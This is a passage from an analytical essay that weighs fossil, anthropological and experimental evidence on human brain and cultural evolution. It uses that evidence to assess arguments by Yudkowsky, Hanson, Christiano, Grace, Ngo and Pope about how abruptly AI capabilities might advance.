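The floor applies only to the mutations that succeeded, so it doesn't rule out diminishing returns in which useful mutations became rarer but each was worth as much as before. To rule that out, Yudkowsky needs to show that progress did not slow down, so he still depends on the fossils.

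### Growth in the fossil record

A skull preserves the approximate volume of the brain it held. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combines fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 specimens from the last 3.2 million years and averages the volumes over periods of 100,000 years, about the margin of error in the dates. Brain size changed little until 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, changed little again until 0.7 million years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago.

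The second period of growth lasted 0.7 million years and the first lasted 0.5 million, so there is no sign of a tenfold slowdown. But the pattern depends on how the data are divided into periods. When Gingerich used each date separately, the series looked mostly static, and when he drew a single line through all the data, growth looked steady. Other papers also find that growth was uneven. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* (2023) uses 193 fossils and reports that brain size grew very slowly until about two million years ago. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) puts the upturn in brain size relative to body size at around 2.5 million years ago, when our genus appeared.

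In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analyzed 285 skulls and found that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in later species than in earlier ones. They separated changes within a species over time from differences between species' averages, which a single timeline mixes together. They also allowed for body mass and for how closely the species were related. Because the dates, the family tree and the classification of some fossils are uncertain, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different plausible choices.

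The two studies differ mainly because Gingerich did not sort his specimens by species. The average brain size across all species can stay the same even while brains grow within each species. Suppose one species has brains of 600 millilitres and another 900, and researchers find equal numbers of skulls from each. The average is 750. If the brains of both species later grow by 50 millilitres, but two thirds of the later skulls come from the smaller-brained species, the average is still 750. Gingerich also studied absolute brain size, whereas Püschel and colleagues studied brain size relative to body size. They had to estimate many of the body masses, since 184 of their 285 skulls had none recorded.

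Sorting skulls by species is also difficult, because researchers disagree about where one species ends and the next begins. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, argue that most increases in brain size came with new species and that few species show a clear trend of their own. In Java, the average brain volume rises from 917 millilitres at Sangiran, an early site, to 1,148 at Ngandong, a much later one. This is growth within a species if all of these skulls belong to *Homo erectus*, but it supports Tattersall and colleagues if the Ngandong people were a separate species, as some suspect.

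Average brain size could even rise through extinction alone. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) describes the view of the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge that no hominin species changed gradually, and that average brain size rose because larger-brained species were more successful. The time between two fossils would then partly measure how long some species took to die out.

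Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, question whether there was steady selection for larger brains. They measured 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls and compared how well six models of evolution fitted the changes. For the main change in the shape of the braincase in our own lineage, random drift received 96% of the statistical support and gradual selection in one direction received less than 4%. For the size of the braincase, the best model was stasis, with 84% of the support.

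That last result is odd, because the braincase clearly grew between early *Homo* and *Homo heidelbergensis*, which lived from about 600,000 years ago. The likely reason is that the lineage has only six steps, the first consisting of two skulls, and that the method favours simple models unless a more complex one fits much better. With so few steps, it can hardly distinguish weak directional selection from drift. Hubbe and Harvati accept that they cannot rule out short bursts of selection.

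The fossils thus partly support Yudkowsky on pace, as none of these studies finds that growth nearly stopped in the last million years. But Gingerich's figures also suggest that pace is a poor measure of difficulty. Over the whole 3.2 million years, brain size rose by about 13 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread among people today. His estimate of the change from one generation to the next depends heavily on how he grouped the fossils. With every date kept separate, it is 0.15 standard deviations. The single line through all the data gives only 0.00011, which is just the total increase spread evenly over the 3.2 million years. The smoothed series that shows the four periods gives 0.003. If brain size had changed at that rate in a single direction, the entire increase would have taken little more than 100,000 years. Natural selection could apparently have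 produced large brains much sooner, so for most of the time they must have been a net disadvantage. The dates therefore show when larger brains became worth having, but are not much evidence of how hard it was to improve them.

### When brains began to shrink

Human brains have become smaller since the last ice age. Tattersall and colleagues give an average of 1,499 millilitres for 29 *Homo sapiens* skulls from the Upper Palaeolithic, the later part of the Old Stone Age, and 1,330 for more than 500 modern ones. That is a fall of 11%, though they give it as 12.7% because they divide the difference by the modern figure. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the loss over the last 10,000 years at about 10%, and *Shrunken Social Brains?* reports that smaller bodies don't fully explain the loss. Gingerich's series shows only a slight reduction.

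Tattersall and colleagues suggest that humans switched to a more economical way of thinking, in which they use language to break the world into symbols and recombine them. A smaller brain could then do better work than a larger one had done before. If so, it looks as though humans were already intelligent enough that keeping the larger brain would have brought little benefit. The dates fit this explanation poorly, because Tattersall and colleagues place the switch at around 100,000 years ago, yet the people with the largest brains lived long after it.

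Yudkowsky, too, thought it plausible that the marginal fitness return on thinking had levelled off in recent times. He pointed out that people need not have become less intelligent, since a more efficient brain can be smaller. Still, by his reasoning a shrinking brain is a sign of diminishing returns, at least when returns are measured in offspring. Over the same 10,000 years humans invented farming, writing and science, and their power over the world grew more than ever before. The number of surviving children may therefore be a poor measure for forecasting what extra intelligence can achieve.

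### Did food become cheaper?

Brains can also grow because energy becomes easier to get. In the formula E = a/p, making energy easier to get (a lower p) has the same effect as making thinking more valuable (a higher a), so a brain four times as large could in principle come from easier access to energy alone. The best-known account of this kind is the cooking hypothesis, which holds that cooked food fuelled the growth of the brain. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham developed it, and Herculano-Houzel also defends it. Hubbe and Harvati suspect that meat and cooking released our ancestors from a limit on brain size. *Shrunken Social Brains?* adds that diet seems to be the main predictor of brain size among primates.

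If this is right, a larger brain may have been useful to hominins long before they could support one. The growth of the brain would then not be evidence that the returns to cognition had risen.

Cooking fits only part of the timing. Hominins seem to have mastered fire during the Middle Pleistocene, which began about 770,000 years ago. That is close to the start of Gingerich's second period of growth but more than a million years too late to explain his first. Meat and stone tools might explain the earlier growth, but Tattersall and colleagues note that stone tools date back more than 2.6 million years and did not lead to larger brains in the australopiths, the small-brained hominins who probably made them. Better food seems to have allowed brains to grow without guaranteeing that they would.

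Cheaper energy should also have benefited every organ. Yet humans have three times as many neurons as the other great apes, in bodies that are often no larger, so they must spend a much bigger share of their energy on the brain. This suggests that brains became more valuable compared with other organs, as Yudkowsky says, unless cooking also reduced the energy other organs needed. It might have, because cooked food is easier to digest, so a smaller gut can handle it.

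*Neuro-hormonal Regulation* offers a simpler explanation, in which better-fed hominins grew larger bodies and their brains simply grew with them. But Püschel and colleagues found that brains grew within species, where they saw no connection between brain size and body mass. Body size is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Stronger selection and larger prizes

Stronger selection can look like rising returns. Yudkowsky observes that a contest between two humans is much more likely to depend on who has the better brain than one between two scorpions, where armour matters more. As hominins did more with their brains, selection on brains probably became stronger, so progress could have sped up even if each unit of selection achieved no more than before. Yudkowsky accepts this. The accelerating growth that Püschel and colleagues report is therefore not evidence that improving a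 brain became easier. They connect it with a feedback in which larger brains led to richer social life, culture, technology or language, which in turn favoured larger brains.

Sexual selection is a bigger problem for the idea that each mutation must have improved thinking by some minimum amount. If everybody wants the cleverest partner, someone who seems only slightly cleverer than the neighbours may have many more children. A mutation could then give its carriers 3% more offspring while hardly improving their thinking. Nobody knows how much of the benefit came from such competition, but Yudkowsky concedes that this part is not evidence about machines, since an AI system trying to solve a technical problem gets no extra reward for being slightly better than its neighbour.

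Larger brains might have evolved without any direct selection for them. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, built a mathematical model in which females use their brains to learn skills, their skills to obtain energy, and that energy to build their bodies, brains and ovaries. Only the ovaries directly affect the number of offspring, yet brains evolve from australopith size to modern human size. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, describe the human brain in this model as a by-product of selection for fertility.

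This is less damaging to Yudkowsky than it sounds, because a brain that finds food still indirectly helps its owner to have children, and the lack of direct selection follows from how the model defines survival and fertility. The model's treatment of learning matters more here. The more a female already knows, the less energy she gains from learning something new, so returns diminish throughout. If they diminish strongly, brains stop at roughly the size of *Homo erectus*'s, and they reach the size of the later species' only if returns diminish weakly. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles suggest that culture made the difference, because people who can draw on shared knowledge do not run out of useful things to learn. By the end, the brain is slightly larger than the size that would leave the most offspring.

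The model therefore describes a curve that keeps flattening even as it rises over time, which is also the most natural reading of Yudkowsky's argument. But the model is limited evidence, because *Homo heidelbergensis* and the Neanderthals reach full brain size in it far too early to fit the fossils, and some of its settings were chosen because they gave the right adult brain and body sizes.

### One species left

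Yudkowsky's further evidence is that a single species dominates the world through its intelligence. Millions of species are poisonous, but none has taken over by having much better poison than the others. If intelligence had strongly diminishing returns, he argues, other species should have had time to catch up. Chimpanzees, for example, should have started using a simple language in the long time our ancestors took to develop full grammar.

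For most of hominin history, however, several species lived at the same time. Tattersall and colleagues report that brains grew independently in at least three lineages of *Homo*, in eastern Asia, Europe and Africa. Neanderthals survived until about 40,000 years ago, and their brains averaged 1,415 millilitres, nearly as much as those of *Homo sapiens* in the same period. Yudkowsky would expect diminishing returns to produce near-equal competitors, and this is close to that pattern. According to Tattersall and colleagues, *Homo sapiens* then eliminated its rivals, but a small lead may be enough to leave one survivor in such a contest.

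Chimpanzees are better evidence for Yudkowsky's view, since they had as long to evolve as we did and remain far behind. But a species catches up only if selection pushes it in the same direction, and chimpanzees may have had little to gain from language, given how they live.

### The planets where nobody evolved

Everyone who studies the evolution of intelligence lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. If evolution failed to produce it on a trillion other planets, no one would be there to observe the failure. Our history could therefore make intelligence look much easier to evolve than it is. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed this problem in 2012. Yudkowsky explains a simplified version of their main result, which resembles an earlier result of Hanson's.

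If many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, and every lock takes at least ten hours on average, nearly all of them will fail. The few who succeed will have spent about as long on one lock as on another, even if one normally takes ten hours and another a hundred.

An example shows why. A lockpicker has two hours to open two locks, one after the other. Lock A takes anything from 0 to 200 hours, with every time equally likely, and lock B takes anything from 0 to 20 hours. The chance of opening A in any given six-minute interval within its range is 1 in 2,000, and for B it is 1 in 200. A lockpicker is therefore as likely to spend 70 minutes on A and 20 on B as the other way round. Only one lockpicker in 2,000 opens both in time. On average, those who succeed spend 40 minutes on each lock and have 40 minutes left over, so you couldn't tell from their times that A is ten times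 as hard as B.

A hard step in the history of life is one that would usually take longer than a planet has available. On planets where intelligence did evolve, the hard steps should be spread fairly evenly over time, however hard each one was. If there were five hard steps in five billion years, the chance that a given one took less than five million years would be about 0.5%. *Homo sapiens* therefore evolved from *Australopithecus* too quickly for that to be a likely hard step. Yudkowsky says nearly the same about the roughly fifty million years between our mouse-like ancestors and us. The origin of life, complex cells and many-celled organisms are better candidates, and the last two took about a billion years each.

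So a freak success of this kind probably does not explain the growth of hominin brains. A milder bias remains, since people study this lineage closely because its brains grew so much. *Paranthropus*, a group of hominins that lived alongside early *Homo*, kept small brains until at least 1.4 million years ago and evolved massive jaws for chewing poor food. *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis* still had small brains much later. For these hominins, a larger brain was apparently not worth the food it needed.

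## Did humans pull ahead through individual intelligence or shared knowledge?

Humans have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees have not, but no human could have done it alone. Yudkowsky accepts that this makes it harder to infer the returns to better brains from human success. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate far better, so some of the gap between the species must come from numbers and language. He compares the problem to dividing an investment portfolio's 20% gain last year between shares and bonds, where a larger gain from shares leaves less that could have come from bonds.

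In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of weak points in the usual argument that AI threatens human survival, Grace (2022) attributes human success mostly to sharing knowledge. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average present-day American who can order drinks from across the ocean, along with furniture and electronics. Bob owes this to cultural accumulation, in which people learn from one another and add to what they learned. He also benefits from banks, instant messaging and other means of coordinating with strangers. Grace concludes that a machine with one human's intelligence, and nothing else, should do about as well as Alice.

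The comparison shows that society makes an enormous difference to what a given mind can do, but not that the mind itself matters little. A chimpanzee in present-day America lives among the same inventions as Bob but can use hardly any of them.

### Surviving in the Arctic

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) defend the cultural account against the psychologist Steven Pinker and others, who think humans spread across the globe because they could reason about causes and invent what they needed on the spot. Boyd and colleagues agree that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and causal reasoning, but deny that this is enough to explain how a tropical species came to live in the Arctic.

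Boyd and colleagues' main example is the Central Inuit of northern Canada, where winter months average between −25 °C and −35 °C. The Inuit made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and sewed waterproof boots with needles that left holes narrower than the thread. They burned seal fat in lamps carved from soapstone. They had only driftwood, horn and antler for their bows, so they made short, curved ones and lashed a web of sinew to the back to stop them breaking. Boyd and colleagues doubt that anyone could work all this out alone.

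Stranded explorers provide a rough test. Sir John Franklin's British expedition of 1845 had an extensive library and food for three years. Ice trapped its ships at King William Island, where the Netsilik, one of the Central Inuit peoples, had lived for almost a thousand years. The name of the island's main harbour means "lots of fat", but Franklin's men all died, mostly of hunger and scurvy. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He asked the Netsilik to teach him how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dogs, and he and his crew survived.

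Franklin's men were presumably as intelligent as the Netsilik, so intelligence alone was not enough. But they had only two years, cold and hungry, to invent a way of life. The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland had much longer. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed their older and more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years the group had no kayaks, fishing spears or bows. They remembered these things but could not make them, and their numbers fell. Around 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how to make them, and the population grew again. This is stronger evidence than Franklin's case because the Polar Inuit already knew the country and what the missing tools were for.

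People can benefit from inherited practices without fully understanding why they work. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* describes bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it safe. A dose of cyanide too small to taste can still do serious harm over the years, so a clever cook who kept only the steps that improved the taste might slowly poison the family. Laboratory experiments also support this idea. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, a design can improve as it passes from person to person even if nobody correctly understands why it works, provided that people copy the successful versions.

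### Children and apes

If humans owe their success to a special talent for learning from others, that talent should appear early, before school has improved their other skills. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each did the same 16 tasks over several days. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, and included following a hidden reward as its container moved. The social tasks involved communicating, learning by watching others and working out what someone was trying to do.

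| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks but scored twice as high on social ones. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by a similar margin on both.

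Age may partly explain why the children and chimpanzees scored equally on the physical tasks. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental development ahead of them. Testing older children would bring in the effects of schooling, so the problem seems hard to avoid. The children also did better than both apes on three of the four tasks about causes, so Herrmann and colleagues allow that the human speciality may be understanding hidden causes, including other people's intentions. The tests may also have favoured the children, because humans designed and ran them and chose social skills that matter in human culture. However, the apes had grown up in close contact with people and were bolder than the children with new objects and strangers.

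Herrmann and colleagues report that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones. Dogs have no technology, so social skill alone cannot produce cultural accumulation.

### Why culture may have a threshold

A small improvement in copying can make knowledge last much longer. Suppose each attempt to pass on a skill succeeds with probability p, and the skill dies out at the first failure. The average number of attempts is then 1/(1 − p), which is 10 when p is 0.90, 20 when p is 0.95, and 100 when p is 0.99. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on how suddenly AI might advance, uses this calculation to discuss experiments by Lewis and Laland, which suggest that the usefulness of culture rises exponentially with the accuracy of copying.

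There is a threshold if old skills give rise to new ones, though longer chains alone do not create one. A group might invent seven new skills in each generation for every hundred it already has. If it passes on 90% of its skills, every 100 skills become 97 in the next generation. If it passes on 95%, they become 102. After fifty generations, a group that started with 100 skills would have about 22 at the lower rate and about 269 at the higher one. A modest change in the brain that made copying slightly more accurate could therefore have allowed a species that had been losing skills to start accumulating them.

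The number of learners matters too. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, models a group in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most people fall short, typically by an amount α, but their results vary, and β measures how widely. A few do better than the person they copied, by luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. With N learners, average skill changes in each generation by

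−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

In this model, a skill improves only if the number of learners, N, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577), where α/β measures how hard the skill is to pass on. At a ratio of 7, a group needs about 620 learners to keep the skill from decaying. At 8 it needs about 1,670, and at 9 about 4,550. Each skill has its own threshold, so a shrinking group can lose its most difficult skills while it keeps improving the simple ones. Adding people is also a poor substitute for better copying, since each increase of 1 in the ratio requires 2.7 times as many learners.

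### Did Tasmania lose its tools?

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island had about 4,000 people, which he estimates gave a typical skill about 800 learners. In the model, that many learners can maintain skills with a ratio of up to about 7.3. The Tasmanians had around 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more. One site, Rocky Cape, had three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago, after which bone tools disappeared. Fish bones, once plentiful, had vanished from the island by about 3,800 years ago.

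Some archaeologists reply that the Tasmanians gave up fishing and sewn clothing because these were not worth the effort in their climate. Henrich compares them with the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived in a colder but otherwise similar place. The Fuegians fished with nets and barbed spears, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. Their population was at least twice as large as Tasmania's, and they kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

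Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the facts and the model. They say bone points are the only artefact that the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which were harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, but Henrich describes crude rafts that women pulled along while swimming beside them. The evidence that the Tasmanians once fished is also doubtful, because the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals. Henrich answers that it would be just as puzzling if the Tasmanians had never learned to fish. That may be true, but then their lack of fishing would not be evidence that skills decay.

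Vaesen and colleagues also object that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents and don't all seek out the best expert. Henrich had considered a mixture of learning from parents and learning from the best expert, and found that it slows change without moving the threshold. But if children learn only from a parent, or copy whatever is most common, the link with population size disappears. The case against the model is less clear than Vaesen and colleagues suggested in 2016, since Vaesen had concluded in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) that the model largely held up under more cautious assumptions.

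Comparisons between societies give mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Vaesen and colleagues later counted eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation. Only two found that population size mattered, while four found that toolkits were related only to environmental risk. The two that found population size mattered looked at food-producing societies, and neither accounted for larger societies having more specialists, who get more practice.

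Experimental results also conflict. The *Trade-offs* review cites studies in which larger or partly connected groups accumulated more. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, however, paper planes flew further over the generations when participants could copy one earlier plane, but not when they could copy two or four. Too many examples may have overwhelmed their memory. People working alone improved about as much as those who could copy one plane, so this task is a poor guide to skills that nobody could invent alone.

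Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that a smaller population loses complex skills. The broader claim that people rely on knowledge they could not recreate does not depend on the Tasmanian case. The Polar Inuit are clearer evidence for it, because visitors recorded which tools the group lacked.

### Minds that can use an inheritance

Culture can accumulate only in minds that can absorb it. Yudkowsky imagines chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly between brains through a computer link. Even in a million years, they would probably not understand linear algebra. Being able to form words doesn't seem to be enough either, since *Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that parrots can do so but have not developed even a simple language.

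The essay offers three possible main reasons why other animals have so little culture. Advanced cultural skills may be of little use without human-like mental and social abilities (40% likely), they may be too complex for other animals to acquire (15%), or evolution may never have selected for them directly (45%). The third explanation is close to an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. These probabilities are the essay's rough guesses, but under either of the first two explanations, better minds had to come before culture could take off.

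*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), by Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, uses a computer model to show how individual intelligence and shared knowledge could have increased each other. In the model, a larger brain is a disadvantage in itself but can hold more useful knowledge, which helps its owner survive and reproduce. Individuals can find things out for themselves or learn from others. If copying is accurate enough compared with what they could discover alone, knowledge builds up and larger brains become an advantage, and these hold still more knowledge. The process can also reverse, since a species that began to copy less accurately would evolve smaller brains. Copying also depends on some individuals making the first discoveries.

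In a loop like this, human success can't meaningfully be divided into a share due to brains and a share due to culture, just as a field's area can't be divided between its length and its width. For forecasts, this means that a large role for culture in the past does not imply low returns to intelligence now. If a person's power were ability multiplied by inherited knowledge, knowledge could account for a thousandfold difference between humans and chimpanzees and ability for only a threefold one, yet doubling ability would still double power.

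Grace thinks the returns to a single mind are low because each person adds so little to shared knowledge. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took around a hundred thousand people several years, even with a mathematician as brilliant as John von Neumann among them. In her view, people who expect a slightly superhuman machine to invent better weapons by itself are confusing what a human can do with what a society can do.

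### Can the same gain happen again?

Hanson uses the cultural account to argue against a sudden leap by one AI system. In *The Age of Em* (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*), he says humans seem to have beaten other primates mainly by sharing culture. Sharing plausibly has a threshold, so a small difference in brains could have been enough to cross it. If a species crosses that threshold only once, a machine that exceeds us in raw ability as much as we exceed chimpanzees need not gain a comparable advantage.

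Yudkowsky replies that humans may be 1% of the way past the threshold, not 99%. A surgeon with twenty years of practice cannot copy her skill into a student, but AI systems could copy whole skills and even themselves, like thousands of Einsteins who shared their thoughts.

He then gives the strongest objection to his own reply: the first 1% of knowledge sharing might be worth more than all the rest. If a group's achievements depend on its size multiplied by the share of knowledge it passes on, a thousand people who pass on 1% will beat a hundred million who pass on nothing. But a thousand people who pass on everything, with a score of 1,000, will lose to a hundred million who pass on 1%, with a score of a million. Yudkowsky doubts that real groups follow such a simple formula. He also asks why printing, which came long after speech and writing, seems to have been followed by larger gains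 than either. That is a fair question, although much else changed in the centuries after the printing press. The thousand perfect sharers also lose only because there are so few of them, and the number of AI copies would depend on the supply of computers.

Another possible threshold is generality. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, much as any general-purpose computer can run any program. Yudkowsky finds this less convincing than the argument from communication. Some people never manage to understand linear algebra. With endless time and paper, they could simulate von Neumann's brain by hand, but they still would not understand linear algebra. He concedes that humans seem able to understand every future technology we can imagine. That is weak evidence, though, because we would not have imagined technologies beyond our understanding.

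He ends by observing that every gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice. Hanson needs a reason to think that the large gains are all in the past. Yudkowsky is right that such a young species is unlikely to have found them all, but this does not show that the next one is as large as language was. Nobody can measure how far past the threshold we are. Writing and printing already preserve facts quite well, so perfect copying should help most with skills that are hard to write down.

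### Written and unwritten knowledge

An AI system can read far more than any person, but people also inherit knowledge that is not in any text. Grace mentions habits and customs, lessons learned directly from other people, and objects that embody their makers' work. A factory's owner can use its builders' knowledge without being able to explain it, and someone who reads about the factory online may learn even less of it. Franklin's library and the Polar Inuit's memory of kayaks also lacked this kind of knowledge.

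If individual intelligence matters most, this gap should not hold a very capable system back for long, because it could work out the missing steps from physics and existing data. Yudkowsky suggests picturing a fast-thinking civilization in a locked box with slow internet access, drawing every possible conclusion from what it receives and looking for quicker ways to act on the world.

If shared knowledge matters most, such a system would, like Franklin, lack the knowledge it needs until someone lets it learn from others, as Amundsen did. It would need access to workshops, laboratories and experienced people, which humans could refuse. Grace argues that even with full access, a system twice as clever as any human would not get technology twice as good. It would earn a larger share of the technology that everyone else can buy, and its human owners might keep the earnings.

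The cultural account still allows AI systems to be powerful, because once one of them has learned an unwritten skill, it can pass an exact copy to all the others. In Henrich's formula, perfect copying sets both α and β to zero, so even the smallest group never loses a skill. But the group also gains nothing from lucky mistakes, so every improvement has to come from deliberate experiment. Many such copies would be more like a society than like Alice. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will be better than humans at both absorbing human knowledge and coordinating, which could make them stronger than their individual intelligence would suggest.

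If brains and culture multiply each other, the advantage of being slightly smarter should vary by field. A mathematical proof can be written out in full, and solving a hard problem may depend on one exceptional person. Grace gives the example of a world in which several people can solve problems at level 9 and nobody can solve one at level 10. The first machine to reach level 10 would be only slightly better than the best human, but it would surpass all of humanity at that task. Making a new kind of engine, however, draws on the unwritten skills of many people, and a machine with the same small lead over the best engineer would still need their help.

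## Does the rapid rise of humans predict a rapid rise of AI?

For most of the seven million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated, neither had much effect on the rest of the planet. Our ancestors ended up with brains about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, with hardly any new parts, and humans now decide whether chimpanzees survive. Many forecasters apply this history to AI. They argue that if a modest change to an ape's brain brought so much power, a modest step beyond human ability might bring a similar gain. It might also come with little warning, since nothing about the apes of seven million years ago suggested that their descendants would travel into space.

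### What natural selection rewarded

Paul Christiano published an influential reply in 2018, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length. ("Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming power.) Christiano doesn't dispute that humans pulled ahead quickly, but he argues that natural selection hardly favoured ability in technology, science or culture among chimpanzees, so small changes that would have greatly improved those abilities could go unused. This was especially likely for culture, because shared knowledge makes a group far stronger but selection acts on individuals, who gain little by teaching the next generation. Selection also cannot favour a trait for benefits that will only appear a thousand generations later.

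If breeders selected greyhounds for speed for centuries and then started selecting them for scent, the dogs' sense of smell would probably improve quickly at first, because nobody had yet made the easy improvements. Making the dogs faster would still be as hard as before, so the quick gains in scent would not mean that dogs are easy to improve in general.

Developers want their systems to be useful from the start. If general reasoning makes a system much more useful, they will try to build it in as early as possible, even if this makes the system slower or more expensive. Christiano therefore doesn't expect an AI that, like the chimpanzee, has nearly everything it needs for great power but almost no power. He thinks that before anyone builds a system that could transform the world, someone will have built a slightly worse one that could transform it nearly as much.

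Even Christiano's gradual scenario is fast by ordinary standards. He expects the world economy to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires 19% annual growth, far above anything on record. He also put the chance of a sudden leap at about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Christiano explains the human leap without assuming that small improvements in intelligence always bring huge gains, but he does not show that they never do. He concludes only that evolution is a poor guide to AI progress, so the case for gradual progress rests on how other technologies have developed.

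### Could developers miss something simple?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo divides Christiano's argument into two claims. The first is that simple changes would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, which he gives a 50% chance of being true. The second is that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems, which he gives a 30% chance.

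Researchers have missed such changes before. The field of AI neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in the book *Perceptrons*. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it.

Ngo expects Christiano to answer that sudden jumps are rare in other technologies, even where a field has overlooked a big idea. The research group AI Impacts has collected evidence for this. But Ngo thinks AI is different because people do not design modern systems in detail. They choose a general structure and training method, and a computer then adjusts the system's internal numbers. Nobody fully understands what those adjustments do, so researchers could easily miss an important idea.

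Even developers who know which trait they want may be unable to train for it directly. Good judgement, for example, is hard to score, so they might train a system on tasks that are easy to score and hope that judgement develops along the way. Training would then resemble natural selection in the way that matters to Christiano, because a powerful ability could appear as a by-product of selection for something else.

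Ngo adds that the growth of computing power could make jumps either smaller or larger. If computing power can replace good ideas, its steady growth will smooth out progress between discoveries. But if good ideas mainly help researchers use computing power better, an idea that arrives late will produce a bigger jump, because researchers will have more computing power to apply it to. He thinks AI has probably moved from the first situation towards the second.

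*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* replies to Ngo that what people search for matters more than how well they search. Culture did little for an individual animal's immediate reproductive success, but it plainly increases usefulness. This is a fair answer to the point about overlooked ideas. Developers may miss a good idea for years, but they have a reason to look for it, whereas there was almost no selection pressure for culture. The reply is a weaker answer to the problem of training, because a developer who wants usefulness but can only score something else is not really selecting for usefulness.

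### Yudkowsky's response

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the 2018 essay in an online chat. Yudkowsky thought the essay missed the main lesson of human evolution. He argued that natural selection produced humans by adding a fairly small number of genes to a creature much like a chimpanzee, so a small change to a mind can make it capable in many fields at once. Brains that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans can also design nuclear power plants, even though natural selection never favored an understanding of nuclear physics.

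He also rejects the premise that a slightly worse system would have nearly as much effect. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but nowhere near 10% of the human impact. He asks which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth 10% as much as Amazon, and which cryptocurrency came out a year before Bitcoin with most of the same ideas and 10% of the transactions.

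The business examples are weaker evidence than they look. A shop with a website nearly as good as Amazon's may fail because customers all go to the slightly better one, so a small difference in quality can produce a large difference in sales. The difference in sales is evidence about competition more than about what the worse website could do. Yudkowsky also picked famous successes, which will include more sudden leaps than technology in general.

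His point about chimpanzees shows that such a leap is possible, but not that developers will make one, because they could reach the same breadth of ability through a series of systems that were each useful. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, can absorb many shallow patterns from huge collections of data, and Yudkowsky concedes that it follows a somewhat smoother path than evolution did. But he denies that this makes smooth progress the natural assumption.

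### A limit that machines may not share

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the rapid rise of humans had a specific cause that AI training lacks. (The "sharp left turn" is a supposed moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to many new fields.) An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies. Only its genes pass to the next generation, and selection changes those very slowly. Humans escaped this limit once they could pass on enough of their learning through culture, a threshold Hanson also stresses.

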